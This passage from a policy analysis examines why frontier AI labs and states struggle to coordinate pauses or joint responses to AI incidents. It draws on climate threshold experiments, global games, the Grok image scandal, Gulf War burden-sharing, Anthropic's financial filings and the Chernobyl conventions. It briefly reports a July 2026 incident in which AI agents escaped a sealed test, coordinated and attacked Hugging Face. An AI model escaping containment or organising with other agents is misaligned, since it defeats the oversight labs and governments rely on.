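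Mengesha applies these results to frontier labs and argues that the labs will invest too little in precautions while they disagree about which risks are unacceptable. This seems right, but Mengesha also claims that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold has the same effect, whereas the experiment found that it did not. Labs do not have to agree on whether a runaway swarm of agents would do $50 billion or $500 billion of damage, and agreeing on what would stop it matters more.

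### How much doubt a group can tolerate

The same two economists then varied the width of the range. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that cooperation would fail once an expensive chip returned less than €1 to its buyer. If R is the width of the range, one chip reduces the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R, so buying it is worthwhile when

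15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, so R ≤ 15.8

| Chips needed | Return to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation.

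Nobody can say to within 5% how capable AI agents must be to become impossible to contain, or how many labs would have to pause to prevent that. But the amount of doubt a group can tolerate grows with the stakes. If the students had faced a loss of €100 instead of €15, the limit would have been a range of 105 chips, and in theory they could have coped with not knowing whether they needed 100 or 200. Labs might therefore cooperate despite a lot of doubt if they expect to lose far more from the danger than from a pause. However, only the loss that a lab expects to bear itself counts, and much of the damage from a runaway system would fall on other people.

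### Warnings that arrive late, and targets that cost more

Labs and states are more likely to learn about a danger gradually than to know from the start how large it is. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such learning with 240 people at an Australian university. The game resembled Milinski's, with a 90% loss for groups that missed the target, but most groups knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

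Groups that knew from the start that they needed $120 avoided the loss 90% of the time. Groups that never received a warning had a 42% chance on average. A warning that narrowed the range of amounts that might be needed to $84–156 made no difference (38%), while one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each version, that rise could be luck. Even with the more precise warning, only two groups paid the $132 that guaranteed they would avoid the loss, although this required just $2 more from each player than an equal share of $120.

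The team's latest experiment suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough when preventing it requires a large sacrifice. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 adults, recruited online, into groups of five. When the players knew they needed to give up half their tokens, all 25 groups succeeded. When they knew they needed to give up three quarters, only 16 of 25 did. These players had no doubt about the danger, so something else must have caused the failures, and the most obvious explanation is the larger sacrifice.

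Uncertainty about the higher target made it even harder to reach. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, only 7 of 25 groups contributed the average of 150. For the lower target, a range of 50 to 150 tokens did not reduce contributions, although uncertainty had reduced them in earlier studies. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier games of this type.

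Other groups in this experiment started with the cheaper target and learned halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. They then gave more, but only 7 to 9 of 25 groups reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. A lab that learns late that a short pause is not enough could likewise do more and still fall short. Pledges that players made after the warning predicted their contributions better than pledges from the start of the game, which is a reason to ask labs to renew their commitments after an incident.

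### Unequal groups and the value of talking

Frontier labs differ widely in wealth, unlike the players in most of these games. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, adapted Milinski's game so that some groups had three richer and three poorer students. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds, taking €12 from each poorer student and nothing from the richer ones. The chance of loss was 50%. In some groups, students could announce twice how much they intended to pay.

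| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Unequal groups did better when the richer students paid more early on. In the first round in which they could choose how much to pay, these students paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. The poorer students did not make up the difference when richer ones paid less. Afterwards, 90% of the poorer students agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62% of the richer students did.

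This fits the view that the most capable should contribute the most, but with ten groups in each version, the difference between 5 and 2 successes could easily be chance. Waichman (2019) found that unequal wealth had no significant effect, but that groups succeeded more often when some members stood to lose more than others. If that holds for AI, labs and states could cooperate even when an incident threatens some of them much more than the rest.

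The benefit of talking seems better established, though it depends on what the players know. Announcements helped Tavoni's groups, which knew how much they needed to collect. Students in the chip game could also make pledges, but the groups that had to guess the number of chips still failed.

Wealth also lets some actors protect themselves instead of joining a shared response. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), 7,504 people played a game in which each could buy their own protection for 60 units or help their group of four pay 160 units to protect everyone. The shared solution was cheaper than four private ones, which cost 240 units, but richer players bought private protection almost twice as often as poorer ones, and many of the poorer players ended up with none. All the players knew how large the danger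 was and how much it could cost them, so a well-funded lab that is convinced of a threat may still choose to spend more on its own security.

### How far the players can stand for labs and states

These games usually have four to ten players, close to the number of frontier labs, but in other ways they are a poor match. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies and found that 92 used only students, while just 21 included people such as policymakers or workers in affected industries. In almost all the games, the players started with no history with each other. In most, players were asked to give money to a common fund, whereas a lab that pauses has to stop doing something profitable. The review also cites two studies in which cooperation in a game poorly predicted whether the same people would pay for carbon credits.

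Leaders may not reason very differently from other people. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* summarises Kertzer's comparison of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This gives some reason to apply findings from student experiments to politicians as individuals, but leaders answer to voters or shareholders and can lose far more by misjudging a danger than a student playing a game for €40.

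Players in these games also can't gain from another player's loss, so the games don't model rivalry between the United States and China. They know the range of possible targets and that each value is equally likely, whereas nobody can give reliable odds for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, studies disagree on whether groups do even worse when they don't know the odds.

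The direction of the main effect should still carry over to labs, because it follows from incentives they share with the students. A lab has less reason to make a sacrifice when it can't tell whether its contribution will matter. The success rates and the 5% margin may not carry over, because they depend on the prices and losses the experimenters chose.

### When each actor sees different evidence

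Everyone in the experiments received the same information, but labs and intelligence agencies each see their own tests, logs and reports. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that even small differences between such private signals can prevent coordination when every actor suspects the truth. In their models, known as global games, each player receives a slightly inaccurate signal about the stakes and has to guess what the others have seen.

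In the all-or-nothing game, each of five labs gives up 5 to join and gets about 10 if all five join. Suppose each lab has its own estimate of that payoff. A lab that estimates 10 is confident that joining would be worthwhile if the others joined. But another lab may estimate 8 and worry that a third estimates 6. A lab that estimates 6 may in turn worry that another estimates 4 and would certainly stay out. These worries can spread until labs with much higher estimates stay out as well.

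It is possible to calculate how high an estimate has to be. Suppose each lab joins if its estimate is above some cut-off. A lab exactly at the cut-off does not know how its estimate ranks among the five, so there is a one in five chance that it is the lowest and that all the others will join. Joining is then worthwhile only if

payoff × 1/5 ≥ 5, so payoff ≥ 25

The five labs therefore stay out when the payoff is 10, even though they all suspect a joint response would leave them better off. The calculation assumes that their errors are small and that a lab would act alone if the danger looked extreme enough.

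Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) tested a version of Morris and Shin's model and found that players cooperated more than it predicts. Players were only a little more willing to cooperate with public information than with private signals, but the model still explains why five confidential warnings may achieve less than one public report, which every lab knows the others have read. Morris and Shin also found in 2002 that an inaccurate public signal can do harm, because people give it extra weight as a guide to what others will do.

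### The Grok images, a case with little doubt

In late December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that they could upload photographs of real people and have it undress them. It was soon generating thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, and some of the images were of children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. The images were public on Musk's social network X, so governments did not have to wait for an investigation and reacted within days, though in different ways.

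| Government | What it did in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| India | Gave X 72 hours from 2 January to report what it was doing |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry into X in early January and raided its Paris offices on 3 February |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok on 8 January and opened a formal investigation on 26 January |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January |
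| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation through its communications regulator, Ofcom, on 12 January |
| California | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| Brazil | Gave X five days to stop Grok from producing sexualised content |

Some US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. In mid-January xAI said it would stop Grok from making such images in places where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised new safeguards.

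According to Just Security, the response was uneven because governments were willing to act but had no channel for acting together. It calls this an easy case because images of child sexual abuse are not protected speech anywhere. It argues for agreements that would require each government to respond within its own powers when another reports a serious harm.

The diagnosis is only partly convincing. Sharing information faster would have added little, because the images were already public. Differences in legal powers explain much of the variation in how governments responded. Indonesia and Malaysia could block a service almost at once, while Ofcom had to investigate before it could impose a fine. Governments also had little need to cooperate, because each could protect most of its own users by blocking Grok or making xAI restrict it locally. But people in stricter countries were still at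 risk from users elsewhere who had their photographs.

The case therefore shows that agreement about a harm does not by itself produce a common response. It is a weaker test of whether states would make sacrifices together, because none of these measures placed a heavy burden on any government.

### What an independent investigation can add

After an AI incident, the lab involved usually knows the most and has the strongest reason to play it down, while its rivals may have reasons to exaggerate it. An independent investigation can give everyone the same account. After METR confirmed in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack, each lab knew that its competitors had heard this too. That removes the problem of labs having different private information, though each may still doubt that the others will act.

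Publishing the results is also more worthwhile than leaving each lab to investigate for itself. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled groups whose members can pay to learn how much effort they need. A member acting alone should never pay more for this information than its contribution would cost, because the information is useful only if it changes whether the member contributes. When members share what they learn, groups start cooperating at lower levels of risk.

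In the same model, false information reduced success, especially when it came from members with many connections, but random errors in passing information on did not. The model has not been tested with real people, but it suggests that investigators should worry more about a false account from a leading lab or government than about small mistakes in press coverage.

An investigation can show that something is possible more easily than it can find where the danger begins. The July attack proved that agents could escape a test and organise themselves, which should have raised everyone's estimate of the risk, but it did not show how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them. In terms of the experiments, an investigation can raise actors' estimate of the risk from 10% to 50% or 90%, but it will rarely locate the danger threshold to within a few percent.

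Investigators also depend on whoever holds the evidence. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers relied on the Soviet account of the Chernobyl disaster and mainly blamed the reactor's operators. In 1992, with more information, they gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design. Until then, operators of similar reactors elsewhere had reason to think that better discipline would keep them safe. Investigators of an AI incident who see only the logs a lab chooses to provide could make the same kind of mistake.

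Even an accurate report persuades only people who trust its source. Sacks doubted that METR was independent of Anthropic, and Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to doubt an investigation run from the United States. A team that included experts chosen by both governments would be slower and might not agree, but any finding it reached would be much harder for either government to dismiss.

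Labs and states can get around some of the remaining doubt by choosing a threshold for action themselves. They could agree, for example, to pause whenever outside evaluators find that a model has escaped a sealed test. Everyone would then know exactly when to act, even if nobody knew where the real danger began. But crossing a chosen threshold does not automatically bring disaster, so fear alone will not make members comply. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions for climate agreements with this problem, and an agreement among labs would similarly need some penalty for members that did not pause.

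## How military costs differ from commercial and reputational ones

In the experiments on danger thresholds, players gave up only money. In a real joint response, a state can lose soldiers' lives or secret access to a rival's computers, a lab can lose customers, and either can lose the trust of people it depends on. Military costs are losses of security or of the means to use force, commercial costs are losses of income or company value, and reputational costs are losses of other people's trust.

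| | Military | Commercial | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can money compensate for it? | In part: for fuel and equipment, but not for lives or secrets | Largely, unless the loss is too big for anyone to cover | Rarely |
| Can the actor reverse it? | Often not | Often, except when rivals have taken its customers or its lead | Slowly, by behaving differently |
| Does it depend on rivals' losses? | Heavily, between adversaries | In part: a joint pause keeps customers from leaving but does not pay the bills | Somewhat: one lab's incident can damage the others or make them look careful |
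| Can outsiders observe it? | Troops and spending, but not secrets | Published accounts, but not the sales a delayed model would have made | Press coverage and resignations, but not private doubts |
| Who decides to bear it? | Governments and legislatures | Executives and directors, under pressure from investors | The actor decides what to disclose, and others decide whom to blame |

Money works best for commercial costs because it replaces what the lab lost. If a pause costs a lab $1 billion and others pay it $1 billion, the lab is no worse off. But compensation has a limit. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Money is less effective at restoring trust, since a researcher who leaves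 a lab because it seems reckless is unlikely to return for a bonus.

An actor is more willing to go first if it can reverse the cost. A lab can pause training for two weeks and resume if no rival follows, but a state that has revealed a secret can't take it back, so it should want firmer promises from others before it acts.

Between adversaries, military costs depend heavily on what the other side loses, for the same reasons that states worry about relative gains. If two rivals each give up a tenth of their aircraft, they are about as safe from each other as before, but if only one does, it is weaker. Two labs that pause together also avoid losing customers to each other, but each still has to pay for its computers during the pause.

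Costs that nobody can see are a problem for any burden-sharing rule. An intelligence agency that uses up its best hacking tool on a runaway AI system may get no credit, because it can't tell anyone what it did. Another problem is that the people who choose a cost often don't bear it. If a president orders a lab to withhold a model, the lab loses the sales. A lab leader who wants the government to disable a foreign data centre won't have to fight if the other country retaliates.

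### Escalation, secrets and lost advantage

Military costs are mostly risks, and the largest is that a limited action starts a wider conflict. When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, which had not joined, hoping to draw it in and drive the Arab members out of the coalition. The United States sent air-defence missiles and persuaded Israel not to retaliate. An attempt to contain an AI system could also escalate by mistake. If a government disables servers that a rival's armed forces also use, the rival may think an attack has begun.

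Using a secret capability can also destroy it. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges and relied on several flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. After security researchers found the worm in 2010, Microsoft repaired the flaws and anyone could study the code. A state that used a similar tool to stop a runaway AI system probably could not use it again. Even warning others can expose a secret capability, because a government may have to show how it has been watching a foreign lab to convince them that the lab has lost control of a model.

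Capable models are also useful for defence, so withdrawing one can weaken the state that wants it withdrawn. Defense One (2026) reported in June on an official's claim that red teams at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and its red teams attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. They had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. A government that gives up such a model has to trust that its adversaries do not have something similar.

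### Allies' fear of being abandoned or drawn in

A state with allies must also consider what they will do. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears abandonment, since its partner may leave the alliance or fail to help in a crisis. It also fears entrapment, which means being dragged into a conflict over a partner's interests that it does not share. Supporting the partner firmly makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, because a partner that is sure of support is freer to take risks. Snyder expected the choice to depend mainly on how much each ally needs the other.

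Suppose the United States asks an ally to help shut down a data centre in a hostile country. Helping costs the ally 1 and raises the chance of a war by 4 percentage points. The war would cost the ally 50, so the expected cost of helping is 1 + (0.04 × 50) = 3. Refusing raises the chance that the United States will later abandon the ally by 5 percentage points. If American protection is worth 100 to the ally, refusing has an expected cost of 5, so the ally helps. If protection is worth only 40, refusing has an expected cost of 2, so the ally stays out. Neither calculation includes the danger from the AI system, so the ally's choice may not reflect how serious it thinks that danger is.

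American allies experienced a form of abandonment in June 2026, when the Trump administration suddenly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The move surprised even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. An ally could respond by supporting American policy more closely to keep its access, or by paying for its own models. By Snyder's reasoning, allies with no good alternative are more likely to do the first. Either way, a state that withdraws a model in an emergency without warning its allies may make them less willing to help in the next emergency.

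### Who sent troops and who sent money in the Gulf War

The Gulf War of 1990–91 is a well-documented case of states contributing troops, money or both to a joint response. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent more than 500,000 troops to the region. Britain sent about 45,000, and France, Egypt, Syria and the Gulf monarchies also sent forces. The US Defense Department later estimated the war's extra cost to the United States at about $61 billion, of which other states covered about $54 billion.

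| State | Paid towards American costs | Sent combat forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $16.8 billion | Yes |
| Kuwait | $16.1 billion | Yes |
| Japan | $10.0 billion | No |
| Germany | $6.6 billion | No |
| United Arab Emirates | $4.1 billion | Yes |
| South Korea | $0.4 billion | No |

Japan contributed about $13 billion in total, which included support for other coalition members and for countries near Iraq that the crisis had hurt. Some of this support was fuel, transport and equipment rather than cash.

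It is not obvious why Japan and Germany paid at all, since the United States was clearly going to act anyway. In *Burden-Sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994), Andrew Bennett, Joseph Lepgold and Danny Unger tested several explanations against what individual states did. One was the theory of collective action, which Olson and Zeckhauser had applied to NATO. Two others were that states contributed according to how much Iraq threatened them, or because they depended on the United States for security. The rest concerned domestic politics, including how freely leaders could act without the consent of their legislatures and officials.

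No single explanation fitted every state. Collective action theory explained the leading American role fairly well, but it could not explain why so many other states gave so much. Dependence on the United States explained much of why Japan and Germany paid, and domestic politics explained why they sent money rather than troops.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Japan pledged $1 billion in late August 1990. On 12 September the US House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Japan paid the full cost of keeping them there, and two days later Japan pledged another $3 billion. In January 1991 it added $9 billion. But the government had to abandon a bill allowing it to send personnel in non-combat roles, because too many legislators and voters opposed it. German leaders believed that their constitution barred them from fighting outside NATO's territory.

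The United States forgave about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt in return for sending troops, a side payment that Japan did not need.

These transfers covered nearly 90% of the extra American spending, but the United States still lost almost 300 service members in the operation, about half of them in combat. Japan got little thanks for its money. When Kuwait took out newspaper advertisements in March 1991 to thank the countries that had liberated it, it left Japan off the list. Japan sent minesweepers to the Gulf that April, after the fighting was over, and in 1992 it passed a law that let its forces join UN peacekeeping missions. If one state shuts down a runaway AI system and another pays for the operation, other states may likewise not treat the one that paid as a full participant.

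### What a six-week training delay costs

Commercial costs are easier to quantify, and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares made many of its figures public. Its revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November will cost it only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in during those weeks, because the company is still selling its existing models. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay puts off about $0.8 billion of sales, a tenth of six weeks' revenue at the third-quarter rate. The loss is smaller if customers wait for the new model and larger if they sign contracts with a rival.

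Anthropic's customers seem to have alternatives. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI that quarter because some of its models disappointed users and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If customers switch that quickly, falling even a few months behind could cost much more than the delay itself.

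Computing bills are a different kind of loss because a lab must pay them whatever its rivals do. By November, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Rijo says this spending is spread over about two decades, so it averages roughly $45 billion a year, or two thirds of what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About $121 billion of it will go to Google's cloud business, so if Anthropic paused and Google did not, Anthropic would be paying a competitor that was also winning its customers.

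A pause might save some money too. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computers rented at short notice, which cost it much more than its long-term contracts. This spending and $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations were the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million. A company that is short of computers can use the ones it frees from training to serve customers, or rent fewer. The six-week delay may therefore be fairly cheap, but a pause of several years would be harder to afford. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even if it kept all of the $81 billion that its share offering raised in November, it would have about a quarter of what it has promised to spend, and it needs revenue to pay the rest.

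Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much of the cost of waiting depends on rivals. He wants a rule that would make every lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though the company may lengthen it later. One would expect this gap if most of the cost of waiting came from rivals that do not wait.

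Some costs will never appear in a company's accounts. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It is hard to say what these people would otherwise have produced.

### Investors and OpenAI's postponed share offering

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay, Nolan reports, although labs often cite pressure from investors as a reason they can't slow down. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of good management, or decided that six weeks did not matter. The price may also have risen because of rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company had warned investors in its filing that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its policy treats AI as dramatically speeding up progress, so a precaution should not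 have been a complete surprise. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause, especially if a rival pulled ahead during it.

Anthropic's leaders are also unusually well protected from their shareholders under the arrangement described in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who object to a delayed model can sell their shares, but they can't remove Amodei over it.

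OpenAI's most widely noticed commercial sacrifice was its decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026. Sam Altman said in September that "given everything happening with safety", it would be a bad moment to do so. But safety was probably not the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Markets were unsettled, and shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX had jumped after their sale to the public and then tumbled. Safety may have given OpenAI a good public reason for a delay that was likely anyway.

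OpenAI also did not necessarily lose the money it would have raised by going public on schedule. It can sell the shares later, for more or for less, and has sought private investment in the meantime. Altman presented staying private as an advantage, saying of the safety work that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. Berkowitz and Phifer thought his decision put pressure on Amodei, who had called for a slowdown the same day. But Anthropic still went ahead in November with the largest initial share offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

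A lab can also reduce the commercial cost by withholding only the dangerous part of a product. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely but at first offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most customers would lose little. This works against misuse, but it helps less if the danger is that the model escapes from the lab before release.

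### Blame for reporting an incident, and blame for hiding one

Fear for its reputation can make a state or lab join a response or stay out. The Covid-19 pandemic showed that a country can suffer for reporting a danger openly. On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found a new variant of the virus, soon named Omicron. Within a day, Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries, and dozens of other governments also imposed bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this amounted to punishing the country for being good at detecting variants.

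South Africa had reason to object to the travel bans imposed after it reported Omicron. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it was in Europe before South Africa's announcement. Britain lifted its travel restrictions on southern Africa in mid-December, when Omicron was spreading quickly at home. The bans may have delayed the variant's spread a little in some places, but South Africa lost visitors in its summer holiday season, and nobody compensated it. A health ministry that remembered this might wait a week before reporting the next variant.

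For companies, being caught hiding an incident may do more damage than disclosing it. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared American companies that disclosed cyberattacks with companies that kept quiet until someone else found out. In the month when investors learned of the attack, share values fell by about 0.7% in the first group and 3.6% in the second. Part of the difference is probably due to companies hiding their worst attacks, so a company can't assume that disclosure would have avoided the whole difference. The comparison also leaves out attacks that nobody ever discovered, which is the outcome a company hopes for when it keeps quiet.

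The evidence on AI companies is thinner and mixed. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led to Alabama's investigation, and its later admission that it could have reacted sooner gave critics more material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other breaches prompted some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI in general, so OpenAI's rivals shared the blame. Yet OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI did better than Anthropic in the quarter that included the attack and most of the bad publicity. Customers may care more about how well a model works than about what it did to another company.

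In April, Anthropic made its most consequential disclosure, that its model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Defense One, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries eventually joined the programme that gave defenders early access to the model. But Axios reports that the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Two months later, the administration was restricting who could use the model. A lab watching this could correctly conclude both that openness attracts partners and that it invites regulation.

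Keeping up the pace also damages a lab's reputation, especially if the lab recruits people who worry about AI. By November, several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days later, and critics like these are among the people Amodei would most want to convince.

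Refusing a government can also harm a lab. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decided, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases. The refusal may also have improved Anthropic's reputation among some employees and members of the public. Whether a decision helps or harms a lab's reputation therefore depends on whose opinion the lab most needs.

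Nobody has yet compared AI companies that disclosed incidents with similar companies that hid them, and doing so would be difficult because outsiders can't distinguish a well-hidden incident from no incident. On the evidence so far, disclosure has caused AI labs more trouble with governments than with customers.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A dispute in December 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, involved military, commercial and reputational costs. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on the subject and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

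That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The labs had not broken encryption, but they thought they might with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports of such a request and said it was not slowing AI, according to the journalist Maura Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

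In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said that each had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

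For the government, the main cost was military. A method for breaking encryption is valuable to an intelligence agency and dangerous in an enemy's hands, and VandeHei reports that some officials feared China would steal the labs' work. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would also give the United States less warning if China found the weaknesses by itself. Two labs found weaknesses independently, which makes it more likely that a Chinese lab would too.

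The commercial cost is modest for the labs and larger for everyone else. Both companies are replacing their own encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, with newer methods that do not have the weaknesses. Banks, hospitals and governments will have to do the same work, though none of them took part in the research or the decision.

Staying silent would have looked terrible if the findings had leaked, and rumours were already circulating in late November, but saying too much could have caused a panic or helped an attacker. The government also had trouble striking this balance. In a statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while in a separate notice that day the NSA described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption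 Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies avoided South Africa's experience by agreeing on the timing with the government first. It also helped that they could offer the public a remedy along with the bad news.

Two rivals accepted similar restrictions at the same time, which was one of the closest approaches to a joint response in 2026. But neither company said how it could check that the other was complying. The companies were also under some pressure to cooperate. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A lab that depends on the government's goodwill to release its next product has a commercial reason to accept a military request, but outsiders can't tell how much that reason mattered here.

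## Whether participation can be arranged after an incident begins

OpenAI and Anthropic had time to agree on what to tell the public about encryption after their models found the weaknesses. There may not always be time. Some researchers think only a crisis will persuade labs and states to accept sacrifices, so agreements have to be made after one. Others think an AI incident could spread too fast for anyone to negotiate during it, so agreements have to be made beforehand.

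Both claims can be true. States and labs may be unwilling to commit before an incident and then not have time to do so during one. In that case, the best chance of an agreement would come just after an incident that was frightening but not catastrophic.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that crises are important because the United States and China will cooperate only when doing nothing would be worse for them than cooperating. The United States, they say, sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty, and China can't let outsiders inspect its model weights. They do not recommend waiting for a crisis, and much of the paper is about what to prepare. Mengesha is more worried about time, and writes that waiting for a crisis to produce the necessary institutions is "not a coordination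 strategy that anyone should choose".

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions:

- **Early notification.** A state must promptly tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, about a nuclear accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. It must give the time, the place and other details needed to limit the harm. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.
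- **Assistance.** A state can ask others for help after a nuclear accident. A state that receives a request must quickly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to help.

Governments moved this fast partly because they could start from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Government experts turned those guidelines into draft treaties in four weeks that summer.

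Neither convention demanded much of its members. Governments did not adopt a stricter agreement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. It sets binding duties for the safety of civilian nuclear power plants, but it has no penalties and relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

The two conventions also came too late to help at Chernobyl, where the fire had been out for months. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a disaster can get states to agree on modest duties for the next emergency, but not that they can arrange a demanding response during one.

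### Three other crises and four conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues examined three other crises, using published sources and interviews. They concluded that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because the harm fell on all the major powers, suitable institutions already existed, the cause was clear, and a few bodies had the authority to act. The table summarises their cases and adds the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened four months after they published.

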